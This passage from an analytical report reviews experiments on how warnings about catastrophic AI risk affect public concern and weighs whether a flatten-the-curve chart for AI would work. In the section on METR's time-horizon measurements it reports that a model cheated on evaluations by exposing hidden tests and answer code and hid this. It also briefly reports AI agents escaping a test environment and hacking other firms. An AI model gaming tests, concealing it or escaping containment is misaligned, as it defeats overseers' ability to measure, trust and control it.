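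The effect would matter only if it lasted until a vote or a crisis. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* cites studies in which people still estimated the consensus more accurately days or weeks after reading about it. But the message addresses that belief most directly, and remembering a percentage is easier than keeping a new opinion on policy while politicians and friends argue against it.

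## What do experiments on communicating catastrophic AI risk show?

Texts and videos about catastrophic AI risk can make people more concerned, at least for a few minutes. There is little evidence that the extra concern changes which policies people support or leads them to act. Hardly any of the research involves graphics, and a limited search on 4 December 2026 found no experiment that randomly assigned people to see a graphic of AI risk. The search did not look specifically for tests of charts of AI progress, so it may have missed some.

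An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers who think AI poses such a risk mostly fear that people will lose control of AI systems more capable than they are. Nothing like this has happened before, so campaigners cannot show people its effects in the way they can show a full hospital ward to warn about a disease.

### How much do warnings raise concern?

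*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the best evidence. It reports three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom between February and June 2024. Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to read either nothing or five news headlines with short lead texts and no graphic. The headlines covered AI as a catastrophic threat, its present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits.

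The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. If answers had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, as is common on such scales, these effects are about d = 0.2, similar to the effect of redesigning a COVID-19 graphic. On a ten-point scale, the rise in June was 0.31 points, about half what the five-point result would suggest, and it was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests (P = 0.25).

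Surveys without a comparison group have also found that concern rises after people see news about AI risk. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to reduce existential risks, asked 500 American and Dutch people how likely AI was to cause human extinction within a century, before and after they saw one news article or video. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. *AI x risk in the news*, the organisation's follow-up with 350 Americans in April 2023, found that average concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a 0–10 scale, depending on the news item.

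As with the animations in Guatemala, people may have guessed how their answers were supposed to change. The Observatory also asked them to list three events that could cause human extinction. In the earlier study, about 40% ranked AI higher afterwards or mentioned it for the first time, but this partly measures memory, because anyone who has just watched a clip about AI and extinction will have AI in mind. Estimates rose more after videos than after articles. This comparison is the closest these studies come to testing pictures, but the videos and articles also differed in their speakers, arguments and length.

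Results from a live event are hard to interpret for the same reason. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book, gave the talk, and Kestin put counterarguments to him. Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered both surveys. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. This overstates the change because respondents chose from broad ranges, so the median could only jump from one range to the next. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of respondents gave the same answer both times.

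Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it raised their estimate, while none of the ten self-described experts did and two lowered theirs. A warning may have most effect on people who have not heard it before, but newcomers may also be quicker to go along with a speaker. The audience was far from typical, since 93% already agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll.

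In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans excerpts from articles about catastrophic AI risks. Afterwards, these readers viewed AI's effect on society less positively and were less confident that testing AI systems can make them safe. The evidence that views about society changed is very strong, as the data were about 147,000 times more likely if those views had changed than if they had not. The evidence on whether people became more worried about losing control of AI was inconclusive.

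The fall in confidence in testing is less certain than it looks, because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading. If the later questions were harder to agree with, confidence would have appeared to fall whatever people read. Another 718 people in the study answered these same questions before and after reading neutral texts about AI. Comparing the two groups would have shown whether the catastrophic articles lowered confidence, but the researchers compared those articles' readers only with their own earlier answers. If the fall is real, it should worry campaigners, because the articles would have weakened belief in safety testing, one of the main remedies campaigners propose. Forecast charts similarly lowered confidence in masks in the experiment by Smith and colleagues.

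### Nearer dates and individual victims

A forecast of when AI will reach some ability is the nearest written equivalent of a chart of AI progress. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports an experiment that Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran in March 2024. They randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to read either no forecast or a forecast of job losses from "transformative AI", dated 2026, 2030 or 2060. An earlier date generally did not make people more concerned about job losses, nor did it raise support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Together, the forecasts raised concern about unemployment caused by technology, compared with no forecast, but did not change policy preferences.

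The experiment had about 610 people in each group, enough to reliably detect a difference of around d = 0.16 between two dates, so a large effect is unlikely. The result also fits the 63-country climate trial, in which making climate change feel closer did not lead people to plant more trees.

The forecasts may have failed because people did not believe them. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about losing a job. Menon and Zhang suggest that this forecast may have seemed more credible than a warning of imminent disruption, but this is a guess because they did not test credibility. The dates also may not have differed in their effects, since a significant result for one and not another doesn't show a difference between them. If credibility is the reason, the same experiment might turn out differently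 now, because people have seen AI systems do much more than they had in early 2024. An experiment on jobs also can't show how people would respond to a forecast of when AI might escape human control.

Another approach is to tell one victim's story instead of giving statistics. The forum post *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an honours project, led by Tabi Ward, that tested this. Each of the 1,794 participants, from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, read one short, text-only story about a danger from AI, such as a biased facial recognition system, a harmful chatbot or an AI-designed chemical weapon. Some stories followed one victim, while others used statistics to describe the size of the problem.

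Concern rose after every kind of story, but there was no comparison group that read an unrelated story, so the study can't show how much of the rise the stories caused. The comparison between versions is sounder. The story of one victim left people 0.06 points more concerned than the statistical version did (P = 0.016), which implies an effect of at most about d = 0.11. The researchers conclude that individual victims raised concern because they made the danger more vivid, not because they changed how controllable it seemed. That explanation is plausible but relies on a correlation between people's ratings of vividness and their concern.

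Extinction is a difficult subject for this method because it has no victims yet. The most compelling story in the project, and the only one set in the future, was about a victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, so an imagined victim can apparently work as well as a real one. But nerve agents are familiar weapons, and it may be much harder to write a believable story about one person's death in an AI takeover.

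Noah Wilson makes stronger claims from a pilot study of 100 Americans, 20 of them his friends and relatives. He randomly assigned them to read one of four texts, then asked how the reading had changed their views. Of the 25 people who read a three-minute article about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, 13 (52%) said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks. Wilson had no comparison group that read something unrelated, and asking people how much their concern has changed encourages them to report a change.

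Wilson also reports an effect size (Cohen's f) of 0.228, which here measures how much the results for the four texts differed from each other. He interprets it as a moderate impact of reading the texts on concern, but it would be zero even if every text had doubled everyone's concern. The differences were not statistically reliable (P = 0.18), so the randomised part of the study did not find a best text.

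### Which messages would make people act?

Campaigners may need to do more than raise concern to get people to write to a politician or attend a meeting. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) investigated which messages would make people more likely to act. It tested 18 short messages, three each on children, extinction, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions. Each question showed them four messages and asked which would make them most likely to take action, such as signing a petition, and which least likely. Each person saw each message about three times.

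Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction scored lowest. In the paper's results by group, extinction came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The paper's abstract nevertheless claims that extinction scored lowest "across all demographics", and *From catastrophic to concrete*, a summary by the Centre for Future Generations, one of the organisations behind the study, repeats the claim.

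The researchers' measure of potential to mobilise ranks messages against each other, so it doesn't show how many people each message would persuade. Suppose a message about jobs would persuade 12 in every 100 people to sign a petition, and one about extinction would persuade 10. People might rank the extinction message last, just as they would if it persuaded nobody. A campaign also does not need to persuade the average person. If 90 people in 100 find a message useless and the other 10 give up their weekends to campaign, the message will score badly but can still build a movement. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that warnings of extinction moved them and others in the AI safety community to act, but they regard such people as unusual.

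People may also be poor judges of what would influence them, as the Irish experiment with distancing posters suggested. Nobody in the AI study had the chance to sign a real petition. With only three messages per theme, one badly written sentence could noticeably change a theme's score. An unpopular message about using AI as a therapist lowered the average for mental health, and without it that theme scored about zero, the middle of the scale.

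The researchers have an interest in the subject. Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk. Jai Bhambra works for the campaign agency Blue State, and Rowan Emslie for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They take extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction messages to fail, but they recommend the kind of public campaign that organisations like theirs might run. They tested no images and suggest that future tests could include them.

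The table shows what each study can compare, and whether the researchers recorded an action instead of only asking about one.

| Study | What people saw or heard | Compared with | Action recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Headlines and lead texts | No headlines | Signing a petition, in one experiment |
| Menon and Zhang | Forecasts of job losses | No forecast, or another date | None |
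| *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* | Stories of one victim | Stories with statistics | None |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Short messages | Other messages | None |
| Wilson | Explanatory texts | Other texts | None |
| Hou and colleagues | Articles on catastrophic risks | The same people's earlier answers | None |
| Existential Risk Observatory | News articles and videos | The same people's earlier answers | None |
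| Kestin and Soares | A talk and discussion | The same people's earlier answers | None |

Hoes and Gilardi asked people to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but they do not report in the main text of their article how many signed. Their data are public, so other researchers could find out. Real petitions are also practical in larger studies. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) included signatures on the petition website Change.org as a measure in a preregistered experiment on AI and jobs with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and the same measure would suit an experiment on extinction messages.

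### Does the public think AI can be controlled?

Pollsters more often ask people whether they fear losing control of AI than whether they think AI can be controlled. Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60% of people in various polls say they worry about losing control of AI. In *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a Swedish survey, about a third of respondents expected uncontrollable superintelligent machines, and many of them thought this was more than 20 years away.

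Neither result measures perceived controllability. People may worry about losing control because they think governments could prevent it but are not trying, or may not worry because they think the machines will never be that capable. The Harvard survey asked people to assume that AI companies would continue largely unimpeded, so the answers don't show what people think regulation could achieve. A better question would be "If governments worked together, could they keep advanced AI under human control?"

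Answers also depend heavily on whether the question mentions AI. When the Existential Risk Observatory asked Americans to name three possible causes of human extinction, 7% mentioned AI in December 2022. That rose to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. With 300 people per survey, the latest rise has a margin of error of about ±7 percentage points, so it is unlikely to be chance alone. The trend is more useful than the 34% figure, because the participants came from the online panel Prolific and do not represent the country, and the Observatory warns that some did not take the questions seriously.

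The Observatory suggests that faster progress in AI and news of rogue AI systems in the summer of 2026 may have caused the latest increase. If so, these events had a far larger effect than any article in these experiments. But the survey can't separate their effect from that of the warnings experts and campaigners issued at the same time.

### The dispute over extinction messages

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that extinction messages do not mobilise the public because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers outside their experience. They concede that nobody has directly tested these mechanisms for AI. They also point out that three years of prominent warnings have not produced a mass movement and that few people search online for "AI extinction". But neither fact shows what would have happened without the warnings, and the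 growing share of people who name AI as a cause of extinction suggests that the warnings persuaded some people.

They also credit *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, with mobilising people against a danger that could kill nearly everyone, which complicates their argument. They explain this exception by people's knowledge of Hiroshima and memories of the Second World War. If this explanation is right, the main obstacle is unfamiliarity rather than the subject of mass death. Campaigners might do better to make loss of control easier to imagine than to stop talking about extinction.

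Another objection is that talk of extinction is so effective that it draws attention away from the harm AI already does. A *Nature* editorial made a version of this argument, saying that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial at length and disputes it.

The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi test whether this happens among ordinary readers. In May, catastrophic headlines lowered ratings of how serious AI's present harms would be by 0.42 points out of ten, just short of significance after correction for the number of tests (P = 0.051). In June, the headlines did not reliably change how likely or how serious people thought those harms were, and the estimated effect on seriousness was a rise of 0.11 points. The two seriousness results differ by more than chance would usually produce, perhaps because half of the people in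 May were British and everyone in June was American. Their average is a fall of about 0.15 points, which is small even if it is real.

The forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far when it concludes from this research that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes is more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. People who rate two dangers on separate scales can call both serious. A minister with one bill to draft, or an editor with one front page, has to choose between them, and participants in the experiments did not have to make such a choice.

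Critics who think extinction talk serves the industry mostly worry about that kind of choice. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes their case in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, which scrutinises automated decision-making. He argues that AI executives stress future catastrophes so that present harms seem small and only the companies seem able to manage the technology. As evidence, he notes that European Commission documents from 2021 did not list societal collapse among AI's risks. In September 2023, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the executives' warning about extinction and praised voluntary rules for the industry. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

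This sequence fits his explanation, but it also fits others. ChatGPT came out between 2021 and 2023, so officials may have revised their list of risks because the technology had changed. Governments can also weaken a law because they fear losing business to other countries. Letters, meeting records and drafts of the law would be better evidence of officials' reasons than any survey of the public.

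One part of his argument can be tested. If extinction messages make people think that only the companies can manage AI, readers should become more willing to let the companies regulate themselves. The limited evidence suggests the opposite. In Wilson's pilot, about 80% of people said that reading about catastrophic risks had made them more supportive of federal regulation, and the Existential Risk Observatory found wide support for government involvement among people whose awareness had risen. Neither study had a control group that saw no warning. A randomised experiment could show some people an extinction warning from an AI executive, others the same warning from an independent scientist and the rest no warning, then ask everyone to choose between voluntary rules and binding ones.

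## Would a flatten-the-curve chart for AI risk work?

A flatten-the-curve chart for AI would need one curve for fast progress, one for slower progress, and a line for what safeguards can handle. Some AI company employees and executives make an argument that fits such a chart, but nobody can yet measure the quantities it would plot. The best-known existing chart of AI progress shows a single rising trend and suggests no action. Based on studies of other messages, either chart would probably raise concern slightly, but there is little reason to expect people to act.

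### The argument for slowing AI down

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The tools would make it possible to slow AI down if that became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) went further and described the letter as a call to slow development so that safety and security could catch up. Signatories could support building the tools without wanting to use them yet, so a chart that recommends the slower curve would claim more than some of them may have agreed to.

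A week earlier, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt. In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. He had already argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI moves much faster than political institutions.

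The argument resembles the CDC's case for delaying the peak of an epidemic to allow time for a vaccine. Neither the letter nor Amodei's essay makes this comparison, so its weaknesses do not count against them. One weakness is that an epidemic curve comes down again, while AI systems are likely to keep getting more capable. Safeguards therefore have to keep improving too, and the capacity line on an AI chart would have to slope upwards.

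A simple calculation shows what slowing down could achieve. Suppose people could measure AI capabilities and safeguards on the same scale, and today's safeguards could handle systems four times as capable as today's. Safeguards are then two doublings ahead. If capabilities double *a* times a year and safeguards *s* times a year, the lead lasts

2/(a − s) years

as long as *a* is larger than *s*.

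| AI capabilities double every | Safeguards double every | Capabilities overtake safeguards after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12 months | 1 year |
| 8 months | 12 months | 4 years |
| 12 months | 12 months | Never |
| 8 months | 24 months | 2 years |

In this example, halving the growth of capabilities makes the lead last four times as long. But the slowdown only delays the problem unless safeguards grow at least as fast as capabilities. The last row illustrates an objection to pacing. If safety researchers rely on the newest models, slowing those models may also slow the safeguards, and the lead then lasts two years instead of four. The numbers are invented, so a chart based on them would illustrate the argument but would not be evidence for it.

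Axios describes another objection as a prisoner's dilemma. Every company might prefer that all of them slow down rather than none, but each gains by carrying on, whatever its rivals choose. A company that slows down alone falls behind without making the world much safer, so the signatories asked for government help and an international effort. The blogger thezvi argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that companies and governments must prepare now because it will be too late to coordinate once they need to slow down. But preparation doesn't guarantee cooperation, and a viewer who accepts that slowing AI would help may still doubt that competing companies and countries will do it.

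Others think pacing is too weak. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano wants a pause until developers are much better at securing AI systems and making them do what people intend. That policy would need a different chart, with a curve that stops rising.

### How the AI case differs from an epidemic

The flatten-the-curve chart was based on a simple model, and its vertical axis showed a quantity that health agencies could measure. A similar chart for AI risk would have weaker versions of these features or lack them.

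| Feature | COVID-19 in March 2020 | Catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Causal model | Fewer contacts lead to fewer infections | No agreed model linking AI progress to a catastrophe |
| Vertical axis | Cases or patients | Scores on tests of ability, not amounts of danger |
| Capacity line | Beds, staff and ventilators | No common measure of safeguards |
| An act for each viewer | Stay at home, keep a distance | Vote, campaign, write to a representative |
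| Feedback | Within weeks | Possibly years, or only after a disaster |
| Expert agreement | Broad on the mechanism, less on the policies | Disputed danger, dates and remedies |

The evidence behind the epidemic chart was weaker than its smooth curves suggested. The CDC called the benefit of combined measures unproven, and reported cases depended on how many people got tested. But hospitals could still count their free beds and see how the number changed over a week. For AI, one could measure how many AI agents a company can monitor, or how quickly software makers fix security holes. Because these capacities are separate, a single line on a chart would hide which of them is about to run out.

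Crossing the line would also mean something different on an AI chart than on an epidemic chart. When a hospital has 100 beds and 101 patients, one patient lacks a bed, and the harm grows as more patients go without. Researchers who worry about losing control of AI mostly fear a failure that people can't reverse. A sketch that shows AI rising above the line and later returning below it, like the tall epidemic curve, would misrepresent that fear.

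People need feedback on whether their effort helped. In an epidemic, new cases start to fall within a few weeks if enough people reduce their contacts. If governments slow AI and no catastrophe follows for two years, the policy may have worked or the danger may have been small all along. Counts of smaller incidents could provide some feedback, but they may also rise because companies have improved their monitoring.

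Individual action is the feature campaigners could most easily improve. A chart can link to a representative's contact form, but the viewer's letter would then have to influence a politician, who would have to change a policy, which would have to work. An engineer at an AI company or a member of a parliamentary committee is fewer steps from a safer outcome. Such a chart might therefore be more useful in a briefing for a few hundred officials than shown to millions of people on their phones.

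Experts also disagree more about AI than epidemiologists did about whether contacts spread a virus. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, as seeing "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or a government will be overthrown. The magazine calls the idea that an overthrow could happen that soon an outlier. It reports that most people in the AI safety community think such extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away, and that many people outside it dispute their premises.

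Part of the evidence on AI progress is secret. On 5 November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying this evidence could help other developers speed up. Readers therefore have to take much of METR's report on trust, whereas anyone could check the arithmetic behind the two epidemic curves in March 2020.

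### What METR's chart plots

METR also publishes the nearest thing to an epidemic curve for AI, a chart of time horizons that plots each AI model by its release date and the length of the tasks it can complete. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, the chart has become an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors.

To find that length, METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It gives each task to an AI model six times and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. It gave a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's model o3 and reported that the horizon of the best models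 had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. More recent figures suggest a doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

If *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the model's 50% horizon, the fitted curve has the form

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k)

where *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is always 50%. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had a horizon of about 16 hours at 50% success, as Marcus notes in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, and about 4 hours at 80%, according to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Those two points fit k = 1, which gives a rough idea of the rest of the curve.

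| Success rate required | Longest task, in human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours |
| 95% | 51 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes |

The last two rows are extrapolations. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks. The extrapolated rows still show why Marcus objects to the 50% threshold. A person who gives an AI a day's work and gets a usable result half the time still has to check all of it.

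The phrase "time horizon" is easy to misread. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that carries the chart, explains that the hours measure how difficult a task is for people, not how long an AI system can work on its own. When AI systems succeed, they are usually several times faster than people. The human times come from people new to the project, so an experienced employee might do a "two-hour" task much sooner. An eight-hour horizon also does not mean that AI can do a day of anyone's job, because most jobs involve other people and goals that a computer can't score.

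In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that these problems are so serious that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers or threaten humanity. He objects to the artificial tasks and to the small, unrepresentative group of people whose times serve as the human baseline. His conclusion seems too strong, because models that once managed only tasks that take people a few seconds now complete tasks that take professionals hours. But his objections are a reason not to read the height of a dot as a measure of danger.

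### Why the height of a dot is uncertain

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same way. In some tasks, the model exploited a flaw to reveal hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted these attempts.

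| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these numbers robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. If horizons double every four months, changing the scoring rule moves this dot by about a year and a half of progress. The interval in the middle row runs from less than two working days to more than five working years.

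Under the usual rule, a model that cheats more often scores lower, so its dot looks less alarming to a viewer who takes the chart as a measure of risk. Yet METR recorded cheating and hiding it among GPT-5.6 Sol's undesirable behaviours. METR relied partly on other test scores, which OpenAI shared with it, to judge that the model was not far beyond other leading models.

Even without cheating, the newest dots are uncertain because the strongest models solve most of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. On 20 November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*,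 whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Progress remained exponential on some tasks, but models did worse when the work required judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of them useful.

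The trend is more reliable than the individual dots. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, whereas a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. The analysis could not check whether METR had used more skilled people for harder tasks, which would affect the doubling time.

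A steady trend in task length may not reflect a steady trend in ability. METR draws the axis on a logarithmic scale, so an increase from 3 to 30 minutes looks as large as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that the first increase is much easier, because tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Lewis (2026) objects more broadly in *General capability* that no measure of AI has units that always represent the same improvement, whereas a degree Celsius always represents the same amount of warming. One can therefore say that a model is better than the last one without knowing how much better.

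A linear axis would cause different problems. GPT-4's four minutes would be at less than 1% of the height of Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, so years of progress would look almost flat and the last few months would look like a sudden jump. The experiments with COVID-19 charts suggest that people might worry less with METR's logarithmic axis than with a linear one, but nobody seems to have tested this with time horizons.

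Company data suggest much shorter horizons on everyday work. Naam calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Estimates that extend METR's trend are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. Critics and enthusiasts can therefore honestly give very different descriptions of OpenAI's systems, as reliable for only a quarter of an hour or as able to finish nearly half of the jobs that take a person an afternoon. Neither figure shows how close AI is to escaping human control.

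### A rising line with no alternative

METR's chart shows only one possible future, a rising curve, like the forecast charts that lowered people's confidence in masks. It has no second curve for what would happen if companies slowed down, and it shows no safeguard or action. METR designed the chart to track what AI systems can do, so these omissions are a fault only if campaigners use it as a warning.

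The chart's designers would also have to explain why a rise in AI ability is dangerous. Rising infections or deaths are plainly bad, but AI companies compete for higher time horizons, and investors treat them as a sign of future profit. Without an explanation, a viewer could take the chart as a reason to buy shares. The title and caption would have to provide that explanation, so most of the persuasion would come from the words.

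The chart could include a slower curve, with horizons doubling every eight months instead of four, for example, but nobody knows which policy would have that effect. Governments would also need a measure of AI progress to tell whether it had slowed. OpenAI has suggested one based on how well its models predict text before further training, as thezvi notes in *AI #197*. A single measure would probably not be enough, because a company that knew regulators were watching it might slow progress on that measure and make progress elsewhere.

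### Should a sketch without data persuade people?

Blastland and colleagues argued in a 2020 comment in Nature that experts who communicate evidence should aim to inform people, not persuade them. On this view, a good chart shows viewers what is uncertain and helps them decide for themselves, even if some make choices the experts don't favour. A sketch of AI overtaking a line marked "safeguards" fails that test if viewers believe that someone has measured either the AI or the safeguards.

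The best reply is that in an emergency, when waiting would lead to deaths, officials must recommend something before the evidence is complete, and a recommendation is an attempt to persuade. People's choices also affect others. A healthy 25-year-old with accurate information about his own risk from COVID-19 might reasonably have gone to a party, so only informing him would have done little to protect his grandmother. Defenders of persuasion can add that advice can favour one course of action and still be honest about the facts.

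That reply was strong for distancing in March 2020, because experts broadly agreed that the emergency was real and that fewer contacts would slow it. With AI, experts disagree even about whether there is an emergency. Someone who finds Christiano's six months plausible will see little point in a balanced leaflet, while someone persuaded by Naam's figures will think that campaigners have misread the evidence and are raising a false alarm. The emergency argument can't settle this disagreement, because it applies only if the first person is right.

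If campaigners circulate a chart that predicts a disaster in May 2027 and none happens, many viewers will trust the next chart less, even if it is better. A sketch without dates avoids this problem, but it is harder to prove wrong, so readers should be more cautious about it.

The sketch's publisher matters because readers expect a campaign group to argue for its policy and can discount what it publishes, but many expect a government agency or a scientific body to describe the evidence. An AI company has a commercial interest in how people see both its products and the rules that might bind its rivals. A campaign group could reasonably use a sketch with a caption such as "This diagram illustrates an argument. Nobody has measured these curves." A public agency should do the same and also explain the main reasons why experts disagree. We don't know whether viewers would notice the caption,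 but researchers could find out at little cost. In 2020, Pearce worried that viewers would mistake her diagram for a forecast.

### The missing experiment

An experiment could randomly assign a representative sample of adults to four groups, much like the test of epidemic curves suggested earlier.

| Group | What people see |
|---|---|
| No message | A text of similar length on an unrelated subject |
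| Text | A description of fast and slower AI progress, and of safeguards that need time to catch up |
| One-future chart | The fast curve and the safeguards line, with a short caption |
| Two-future chart | The same chart with the slower curve added |

The text should have exactly the same content as the two-future chart, so that comparing the groups who see them isolates the effect of the picture. Comparing the text group with the group that reads the unrelated passage measures the effect of the argument. Both charts should include the caption that nobody has measured the curves.

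Researchers should first check understanding, by asking whether the chart shows measured data and what the vertical axis means. They can then ask about perceived risk and each belief about control:

- Self-efficacy: "Could you write to your representative about AI this week?"
- Response efficacy: "If many people wrote, would the government be more likely to act?" and "If companies slowed down, would AI be safer?"
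- Perceived controllability: the question suggested earlier, about whether governments together could keep advanced AI under control

Measuring response efficacy, the belief that an action will work, takes two questions. One should ask whether a letter would influence policy and the other whether the policy would reduce the risk, because either can work without the other. A question on policy preferences should make people choose between no new rules, voluntary limits and binding limits, since almost anyone can agree that AI should be "safe".

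Finally, all participants should read the same neutral description of a proposed law and get a form that lets them send a real letter to their representative for or against it. The researchers would record whether each person sent a letter and whether it supported or opposed the law. If a chart doubled the letters on both sides, that would show that it mobilised people, but not that it changed their opinions. The control group, which sees no message, needs the same form, because otherwise the experiment would partly test who knew where to write.

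The sample has to be large, because the effects are likely to be small. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* between two groups, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)²/d² ≈ 15.7/d²

people. For a rise in the share who act from p₁ to p₂, the number is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₂ − p₁)²

| Difference to detect | People per group | People in four groups |
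|---|---|---|
| d = 0.20 | 390 | 1,600 |
| d = 0.10 | 1,570 | 6,300 |
| d = 0.05 | 6,300 | 25,000 |
| Action rises from 3% to 4% | 5,300 | 21,200 |
| Action rises from 3% to 3.5% | 19,700 | 79,000 |

A difference of d = 0.10 is a sensible target for beliefs and policy support, since the nuclear winter infographics and the best climate messages had effects of about that size. The letter-writing measure determines how many people the whole study needs. Rare actions are hard to study because most people in every group do nothing, and the 3% baseline is a guess that a pilot study should check. With 5,300 people per group, the study would probably detect the effect of a chart that brought in one extra letter for every 100 viewers, but probably not one that brought in half as many. Testing three comparisons with a stricter threshold for each would raise the number by about a third, to roughly 7,100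 per group. Samples this large are feasible, since the climate trial had 59,440 people.

About four weeks later, the researchers should ask the same questions again. If only 30% of each group's 5,300 people came back, each group would have about 1,590, enough to detect d = 0.10. The researchers would have to check that the groups returned at similar rates. They should also survey all four groups on the same days, so that news of an AI accident reaches every group equally. They should repeat the study after a major incident, when the same curve may look much more believable.
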